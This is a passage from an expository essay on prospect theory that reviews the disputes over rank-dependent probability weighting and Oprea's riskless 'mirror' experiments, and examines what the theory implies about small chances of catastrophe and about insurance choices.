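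His appeal to earlier studies only partly succeeds. In 2007 Enrico Diecidue, Wakker and Marcel Zeelenberg used much the same method with larger differences between the options and unknown probabilities, and their results mostly supported rank dependence. But they also found that some weights changed when the ranks did not, which the theory rules out. In 1996 Birnbaum and William McIntosh had moved a common outcome, much as Bernheim and Sprenger later did, and found that an outcome's weight fell where the theory predicts it should rise. Wakker regards this as a more serious violation than finding no effect. These studies are evidence that rank can affect an outcome's weight, but not that it does so in the way the 1992 functions require.

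Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, repeated the test online with 697 people in seven conditions. They showed the gambles as pictures and had each subject draw from the distribution 18 times to get a sense of the odds. Six of the conditions required only nine decisions, and some multiplied the amounts by four or sixteen. The average cut in Z across all conditions, scaled to a $5 increase in Y, was $4.34 when X was between Y and Z, and $4.39 when X was above Y. They add that boredom or confusion should also have weakened subjects' responses to probability, but had not done so in the original experiment.

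Wakker replies that they mostly enlarged the amounts, not the differences between the options, and that the differences give people a reason to choose carefully. Only one condition combined real payment with a larger difference, of $20, and he sees a hint of rank dependence there. The scaled cut in that condition rose from $3.52 to $4.07 as X moved above Y, whereas the theory predicts a large fall. If the effect is real, it runs in the same direction as Birnbaum and McIntosh's and counts against the standard weighting function.

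Bernheim and Sprenger defended their work again in 2023. Wakker (2024) replied in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)* that the average difference in the 2007 study was worth about $13 in 2021 money, well below the minimum of about $30 that he had given earlier, though still more than twice $5. He also grants that Bernheim and Sprenger's combined results probably do violate the theory, but he sees this as the familiar effect of splitting outcomes, measured in a roundabout way. The two sides disagree less about whether violations exist than about how new they are and what should replace the theory. The larger-stakes replication that Hirshman and Wu announced in 2022 does not seem to have appeared.

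### How well do the two rules predict?

Richard Gonzalez and George Wu (2022) compared the 1979 and 1992 rules without relying on tiny changes. They estimated value and weighting functions for 47 people from two-outcome gambles over gains, where the two rules agree, and used the estimates to predict the certainty equivalents of 37 three-outcome gambles. For the median answers, the mean error was 6.8% with cumulative weighting and 4.3% with separable weighting, which is the 1979 rule when the worst outcome is zero.

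Which weighting was more accurate depended on whether the worst outcome was zero or positive. When it was zero, cumulative weighting gave values about 9% too low and separable weighting about 2% too low. When it was positive, cumulative weighting was almost exactly right on average, and separable weighting was about 4% too high. Gonzalez and Wu suggest that people who might win nothing think of the other two outcomes as prizes, whereas people who are sure to win something think mainly of the most and the least they could get.

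Separable weighting also failed badly for some individuals. For one participant, it predicted a certainty equivalent of $257 for a gamble with only three outcomes and a top prize of $200. The same defect produces absurd values for gambles with many outcomes.

Market data offer some support for rank dependence where there are many outcomes. Nicholas Barberis, Abhiroop Mukherjee and Baolian Wang (2016) treated each stock's last 60 monthly returns as a gamble with 60 equally likely outcomes, and calculated the gamble's value under cumulative prospect theory. Stocks whose gambles had high values tended to have low later returns, as one would expect if investors overpay for stocks that resemble lottery tickets. Separable weighting cannot produce this preference for rare large gains, because it gives all 60 months the same weight.

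The dispute barely affects the usual parameter estimates, which come mostly from two-outcome gambles, but it does undermine the claim that people underweight the middle outcome of a three-outcome gamble as much as those estimates imply. Rank dependence remains the more workable assumption for gambles with many outcomes. Wakker's bibliography lists 59 reported violations of prospect theory, but he defends the theory on similar grounds, arguing that the positive findings are more numerous and that no rival does better overall.

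### The same pattern without risk

A more recent objection is that the fourfold pattern and loss aversion, though they do appear in experiments, do not reveal attitudes to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and ten were empty. Under the lottery rule, a subject received the contents of one box drawn at random, a 90% chance of $25. Under the other rule, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror of the lottery, the subject received the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $22.50. The mirror looks the same as the lottery and takes the same arithmetic to value, but it has no risk, so any answer other than $22.50 is a mistake.

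The 184 subjects in the main experiment made much the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the pattern strongly in one task tended to show it strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of subjects showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

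Oprea concludes that the pattern comes largely from the effort of combining many amounts into one value. People avoid the effort by using shortcuts, whether or not there is any risk. If so, the weighting function and λ are weak evidence of what people want, and a government should not base policy on them.

### Were the subjects confused?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 75% of the subjects made at least one error on multiple-choice questions about how the lotteries and mirrors paid. Among the other 25%, the median subject valued mirrors at exactly their average and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Many subjects also gave answers that make no sense under any theory. About 21% valued, for example, a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.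 Even among subjects who answered every question correctly, 12.4% did so.

Confusion alone can produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose a subject picks an answer at random from a list that runs from $0 to $25. The mirror for a 10% chance is worth $2.50, near the bottom of the list, so a random answer will usually be too high. For a 90% chance, it will usually be too low. The 1992 experiment also used lists of sure amounts, so careless answers may have exaggerated its results too. Random answers cannot have this effect when people simply choose between $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25, because their choices would split evenly. In Wu's experiment with choices of this kind, subjects took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. The support for prospect theory was imperfect, since only about half chose the 10% lottery.

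In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among subjects who made no errors on the questions, the mean valuations of mirrors still depart from the correct values in the direction of prospect theory, and the departure is statistically significant in every task. About three quarters of all deviations are in that direction. Oprea also argues that the questions were meant to teach the rules. Subjects made fewer errors as they went on, so an early mistake doesn't show that someone was still confused when the experiment began.

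Oprea is right that a median of zero can hide lopsided errors. But careless answers would also produce lopsided errors, since an answer to the $2.50 mirror can be too low by at most $2.50 and too high by as much as $22.50. Carelessness could also explain the correlation between the two tasks, since people who answer carelessly in one are likely to do so in the other. Oprea's data show that mistakes can produce the pattern prospect theory describes, but not how much of that pattern in earlier, less confusing experiments came from mistakes.

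### Would it matter if the pattern were a mistake?

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues differently from Banki and colleagues. He accepts that people can show the pattern without risk, but argues that this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived the value function in 1979 from general principles of perception, such as the way people judge brightness and temperature relative to what they are used to, and also cited evidence from riskless gains and losses. They never said the pattern was rational, and warned that departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences". On this view, complexity helps explain probability weighting rather than being an alternative to it.

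Part of the disagreement is about the word "preferences", which Oprea reserves for rankings that reflect a person's welfare, whereas most economists use it for whatever people choose. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, also says that it is not quite right to describe his paper as a rejection of prospect theory, which has always been a descriptive theory. Wakker's defence is sound as far as description goes, but its drawback is that estimates of probability weighting then partly measure how hard a task is to understand. In Oprea's data, changing the method of eliciting values altered the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

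In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) used experiments with more than 4,000 subjects to examine how researchers decide that a choice is a mistake. The team includes Bernheim and Sprenger, the critics of rank dependence, but its results here favour the view that risky choices reflect real attitudes to risk. They studied the refusal of favourable small-stakes bets and the common-ratio effect, in which people switch to the riskier option when both probabilities shrink by the same factor. When the experimenters stressed that a task was riskless, or counted only tasks that subjects had understood, both patterns became much weaker in riskless choices but remained strong in risky ones.

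However, the study did not find a reliable way to identify mistakes. Tests of whether subjects understood the options did not indicate that either pattern resulted from error, but in riskless tasks, where the right answer is known, such tests missed many bad choices. Subjects' confidence in their decisions was no more reliable. People who showed neither pattern tended to be less confident, so using low confidence to identify mistakes would classify the absence of the patterns as the mistake. Bernheim and colleagues argue that many people who report low confidence mean only that they cannot know how a gamble will turn out.

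Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, who developed the confidence measure, dispute that reading. In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (2026), they repeat the survey with a follow-up question. In 74% of the answers that gave the unknown outcome as the main reason for low confidence, respondents said that it made the best decision harder to identify. Enke and Graeber suggest that the anomalies may result from people's imperfect knowledge of which option is best for them, rather than from mistakes or unusual tastes. Their note concerns confidence and does not challenge the finding about riskless choices.

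The fourfold pattern therefore still describes risky choice, including among people who understand the task. It is unclear whether the pattern reflects what people want, which matters most to anyone who would use the theory to judge their welfare. The pattern's size also varies with attention and skill, which affects prediction. When Oprea tested university students, giving them more training and five times the pay, the pattern was substantially weaker in both lotteries and mirrors.

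## What does the theory imply about small chances of catastrophe?

In the theory's terms, a catastrophe is the worst outcome of a prospect, and usually an unlikely one. The fourfold pattern implies caution about such outcomes. Under the 1992 parameters for losses, a 1% chance of the worst outcome has a decision weight of about 0.040, four times its probability. Cutting the chance from 2% to 1% removes a weight of only about 0.023, and cutting it from 51% to 50% removes about 0.006. Eliminating a 1% risk is therefore worth more than either of these reductions, although all three lower the probability by the same amount.

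Kahneman and Tversky illustrated this in 1979 with a problem they credited to Richard Zeckhauser. Someone forced to play Russian roulette can pay to remove one bullet. Most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three. Under the 1992 weighting function, removing the only bullet reduces the weight on death by 0.231, while removing one of four reduces it by 0.110.

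The worst outcome gets extra weight because of its rank. If there is a 50% chance of something worse, a loss with a 1% probability has a weight of w−(0.51) − w−(0.50), or about 0.006, which is less than its probability. This is about a sixth of the weight it would have if it were the worst outcome.

The value function works in the opposite direction, because it flattens as losses grow. With an exponent of 0.88, a loss 1,000 times larger feels only about 440 times worse. At a 1% risk, the probability weighting has the larger effect, so the formula makes a 1% chance of any loss as bad as a sure loss of about two and a half times the expected amount. A person would therefore pay up to $10 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400. Loss aversion doesn't affect this result, because the payment is also a loss and λ multiplies both sides of the comparison.

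### Below 1%

The 1992 experiment included no probability lower than 1%, and only two losses at 1%. The median student found a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14. The formula gives $5 and $10, which is too high for the first gamble and too low for the second. Tversky and Kahneman described it as a reasonably good approximation only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. They warned that very small probabilities may be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

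The choice of weighting formula makes little difference at a probability of 5% but a very large one at much smaller probabilities. The table compares the 1992 weighting function for losses with Prelec's function at α = 0.65, the value Prelec used when he plotted his function down to a probability of one in a million.

| Probability of the worst outcome | Weight, 1992 function | Multiple of the probability | Weight, Prelec's function | Multiple of the probability |
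|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.111 | 2.2 | 0.130 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 4.0 | 0.067 | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.0084 | 8.4 | 0.030 | 30 |
| One in a million | 0.000072 | about 70 | 0.0040 | about 4,000 |

A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $1. With the 1992 value function, a person would pay up to about $20 to avoid it under the first weighting function and about $1,900 under the second.

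The two functions also imply different values for partial protection. Halving a one-in-a-million risk reduces its weight by 38% under the 1992 function but only 16% under Prelec's. Prelec regards this weak sensitivity to probability as realistic, since two chances in a million feel much like one, and at such odds the size of the outcome overrides its probability.

### Larger and rarer losses

Under the 1992 functions, the badness of a very unlikely loss is roughly proportional to p^0.69 × (size of loss)^0.88. If the loss becomes ten times larger and ten times less likely, the expected loss stays the same, but the badness rises by a factor of 10^0.19, or about 1.55. A person would pay up to $20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million, and up to $32 to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of losing $10 million. The amount keeps rising with every further step of this kind.

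This is related to the St Petersburg paradox, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. In the game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible payment adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, yet people will pay only a modest sum to play. A utility function that flattens solves the problem. With an exponent of 0.88 and undistorted probabilities, the game is worth about $16.

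Blavatskyy (2005), in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, showed that probability weighting can make the St. Petersburg game infinitely valuable again. When p is tiny, w+(p) is close to p^γ, so the weight of a payment of 2^n dollars shrinks in proportion to 2^(−γn), while its value grows as 2^(αn). The sum is finite only if α is smaller than γ. With the 1992 values, α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, each term is about 1.2 times the one before, so the game has infinite value.

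Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, proved that the theory can assign an infinite value to a gamble even when its expected value is finite. The 1992 exponents for losses, 0.88 and 0.69, allow this. For example, if each loss in an endless list is ten times larger than the last and 11 times less likely, the expected loss is finite, but the terms in the theory's sum grow by about 45% at each step. Rieger and Wang also showed that the value is always finite if there is a largest possible outcome. Real catastrophes presumably have one, so the practical difficulty is that the answer depends heavily on the worst case someone thinks to include.

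Blavatskyy listed eight sets of estimates, and only two had a value exponent below the weighting exponent. The averages for gains in the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues, 0.67 and 0.68, barely meet this condition. But if the value exponent for losses is below the weighting exponent, a person would pay less than the expected loss to avoid a single, sufficiently rare loss, and would refuse even fairly priced insurance. If it is above the weighting exponent, the amount the person would pay becomes an ever greater multiple of the expected loss as the loss becomes rarer. With power functions, the theory can therefore predict either extreme concern or indifference about the rarest catastrophes, depending on two exponents that researchers have estimated from much larger probabilities.

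### What households pay for insurance

Insurance choices offer evidence from outside the laboratory. Policyholders can lower their deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves, by paying a higher premium. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that most home insurance customers bought low deductibles at a cost well above the expected benefit. Expected utility theory can explain this only if customers are implausibly risk-averse.

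Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, estimated how 4,170 households weighted the risk of a claim when they chose deductibles for car and home insurance. The menus had more than two deductibles, which helped separate probability weighting from the curvature of utility. Either one can explain why a household would pay a given amount to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500, but they imply different amounts for a further cut to $250.

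Households behaved as if claim probabilities of 2%, 5% and 10% were 8%, 11% and 16%. The 1992 weighting function for losses gives similar values of 6%, 11% and 17%, although it was fitted to laboratory choices. At a 5% risk, a $500 cut in the deductible saves $25 on average, but at the estimated weight it is worth about $55. The two sets of weights no longer agree below the range of the data. In one version of their model, Barseghyan and colleagues fitted a straight line that starts at a weight of 4.1% when the probability is zero. The line describes ordinary claims well enough, but it would give a one-in-a-million risk a weight of about 4%.

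Deductibles involve modest losses, while a flood policy's coverage limit, the most it will pay, involves larger ones. Collier, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) studied both choices in *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes*. Their main sample contained 103,080 policies from the US National Flood Insurance Program, with an average claim probability of 1.33% a year. About 94% of households chose one of the two lowest of six deductibles, and 77% insured their home for at least the full cost of rebuilding it, although almost all paid more than the expected value of their cover. Expected utility theory can explain the median household's coverage limit only with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of at least 112, whereas studies of major economic decisions usually find a coefficient of around 1.

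The 1992 parameters correctly predicted 56% of the deductibles and underestimated coverage limits by 16 percentage points of the rebuilding cost. Expected utility models did worse, predicting 47% of the deductibles and missing coverage limits by 34 points, even though Collier and colleagues had fitted them to these same households. However, the estimated weights differed between the two decisions. Households treated the 1.33% risk as 10% when they chose a deductible and as 3.3% when they chose a coverage limit. The 1992 weighting function gives 4.8%, and no single function can produce both weights.

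### People who ignore the risk

The flood data include only people who had bought insurance, so they cannot be used to estimate how many others ignored the danger. In laboratory experiments, many people do ignore small risks. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had subjects bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some subjects bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The split remained when the experimenters raised the loss to $40, and 50 rounds of experience did not remove it.

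For the $40 loss, the 1992 formula predicts a bid of about $1, which might be close to the average of the two groups without describing either one. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports the same division at higher stakes and with very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing, and many others paid surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were vague, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more. Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated that people might either ignore very small risks or overweight them, but their formula includes only the overweighting and has no rule for when a risk becomes small enough to ignore.

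Earlier laboratory work points more strongly to neglect of small chances. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One proposed explanation was that people ignore risks below some threshold of probability. The other was that each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the last, which prospect theory also assumes. But with the 1992 parameters, the overweighting of small probabilities is stronger than this effect, so the theory predicts that people will buy more insurance against the rarer, larger loss when the expected loss is the same.

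People can neglect a small chance of catastrophe even without giving it an unusual weight. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) try to explain why people often fail to insure against rare, large losses even at favourable premiums. In their model, people maximise expected utility, but finding out the probability takes effort. If a danger seems too unlikely to justify that effort, they never compare the premium with the risk.

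A difference in information may also explain why the flood customers bought so much cover and other homeowners so little. The flood program gives applicants an estimate of what rebuilding their home would cost. *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance* (Gallagher and Mulder, 2024) used data from 24 insurers in Colorado and found that most homeowners did not have enough cover to rebuild after a total loss. Customers seemed to treat insurers that wrote less cover as simply cheaper. These customers may care a great deal about losing their home and still not notice that their policy would not fully cover rebuilding it.

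One proposed remedy is to state the risk over a longer period. A 1% annual chance of a flood amounts to a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, think this could help people who underprepare, but they leave open whether the effect lasts. The 1992 function implies that the remedy should backfire, because thirty separate 1% risks have a combined weight of about 1.19, while a single 26% risk has a weight of 0.30. The remedy therefore makes sense for people who ignore a 1% risk, but not for people who overweight it.

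### Learning about rare events and judging their odds

People face most disasters without being told the exact probability. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev let subjects sample the outcomes of gambles as often as they liked, and found that they underweighted rare outcomes, as is typical in such experiments. Sampling error explains part of this underweighting. Someone who draws 20 times from a gamble with a 1% outcome has an 82% chance of never seeing that outcome. A person who lives for 30 years beside a river with a 1% annual flood risk has a 74% chance of never seeing a flood.

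Barberis, in *The Psychology of Tail Events* (2013), points out that sampling error is not the whole explanation. He also doubts that the finding rules out overweighting in everyday decisions, because people often work out the odds by simple reasoning instead of experience. Stock market investors may even overweight the occasional crashes they have lived through. Shares have historically earned far more than safe assets, as one would expect if fear of another crash makes investors demand a high return.

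When the odds are unknown, Barberis uses a two-stage account that Craig Fox and Amos Tversky set out in 1998. People first judge how likely an event is and then weight that judgment. Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 0.1%, but someone judges it to be 0.2%. The 1992 function turns 0.2% into a weight of 0.0135, more than 13 times the true probability. The misjudgment accounts for a factor of 2 and the weighting for a factor of almost 7.

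In the first stage, people can judge a rare event to be either more or less likely than it is. They tend to judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can recall examples, and they overestimate rare causes of death, perhaps because unusual deaths get heavy news coverage. The same habit can also make people complacent. Before the financial crisis of 2008, few people could recall similar conditions ending in a collapse, and most thought one very unlikely.

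It is rarely possible to tell from choices alone whether people overestimated a small probability or overweighted it. Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge that the households they studied may have overestimated the risk of a claim. The distinction matters for policy because better information could correct a false belief but might not change a decision weight.

### From houses to global catastrophes

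None of these studies tests the theory on a disaster that could kill a large part of humanity. The 1992 experiment used amounts of at most $400, and the flood policies covered at most $250,000. Barberis noted in 2013 that even financial models of rare economic disasters had not yet included probability weighting.

Applying the 1992 functions to deaths instead of dollars is therefore speculative, but it shows how much depends on whether people overweight a small chance or neglect it. The death of 8 billion people would count as about 440 times as bad as the death of 8 million. A 0.1% chance of the larger disaster gets a weight of 0.0084, so it counts as about 3.7 times as bad as the certainty of the smaller one, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Someone who dismisses a 0.1% risk gives it a weight of zero, so the larger disaster does not count at all.

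### Are the weights a mistake?

Overestimating a probability is plainly an error, but Barberis thinks it is less clear that overweighting one is an error. A descriptive theory cannot settle this, so it is a question for theories of rational choice.

Under expected utility theory, a 1% chance of catastrophe should get a weight of 1%. On this view, the catastrophe's utility should already reflect how terrible it is, so adding weight because it is the worst outcome counts its badness twice. The philosopher Lara Buchak disagrees. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that rational people can differ in how much they care about the worst case compared with better ones, as well as in how much they value outcomes and how likely they think them. Two people who value extra money equally may still differ in how much they want a guaranteed minimum. Her main objection to expected utility theory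 is that it has no separate place for this concern.

Her formula is a form of rank-dependent utility and has no reference point, so it does not justify treating gains and losses differently. It also permits much milder weights than the 1992 weights. For example, a person might square the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. A 1% catastrophe then has a weight of 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, and a one-in-a-million catastrophe has a weight of about two in a million, instead of 70 or 4,000.

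An important objection to Buchak concerns choices made in stages. Suppose that a person facing Allais's problem learns that their ticket is not one of the 89 that carry the shared payment. They now choose between $1 million for certain and ten chances in 11 of $5 million, whether the 89 tickets would have paid $1 million or nothing. But beforehand they preferred the safe option in the first case and the risky option in the second. If they choose afresh, they must abandon their plan in one of the two cases, even though they always knew they might face this choice. If they keep to the plan instead, they must in that case take an option they no longer prefer.
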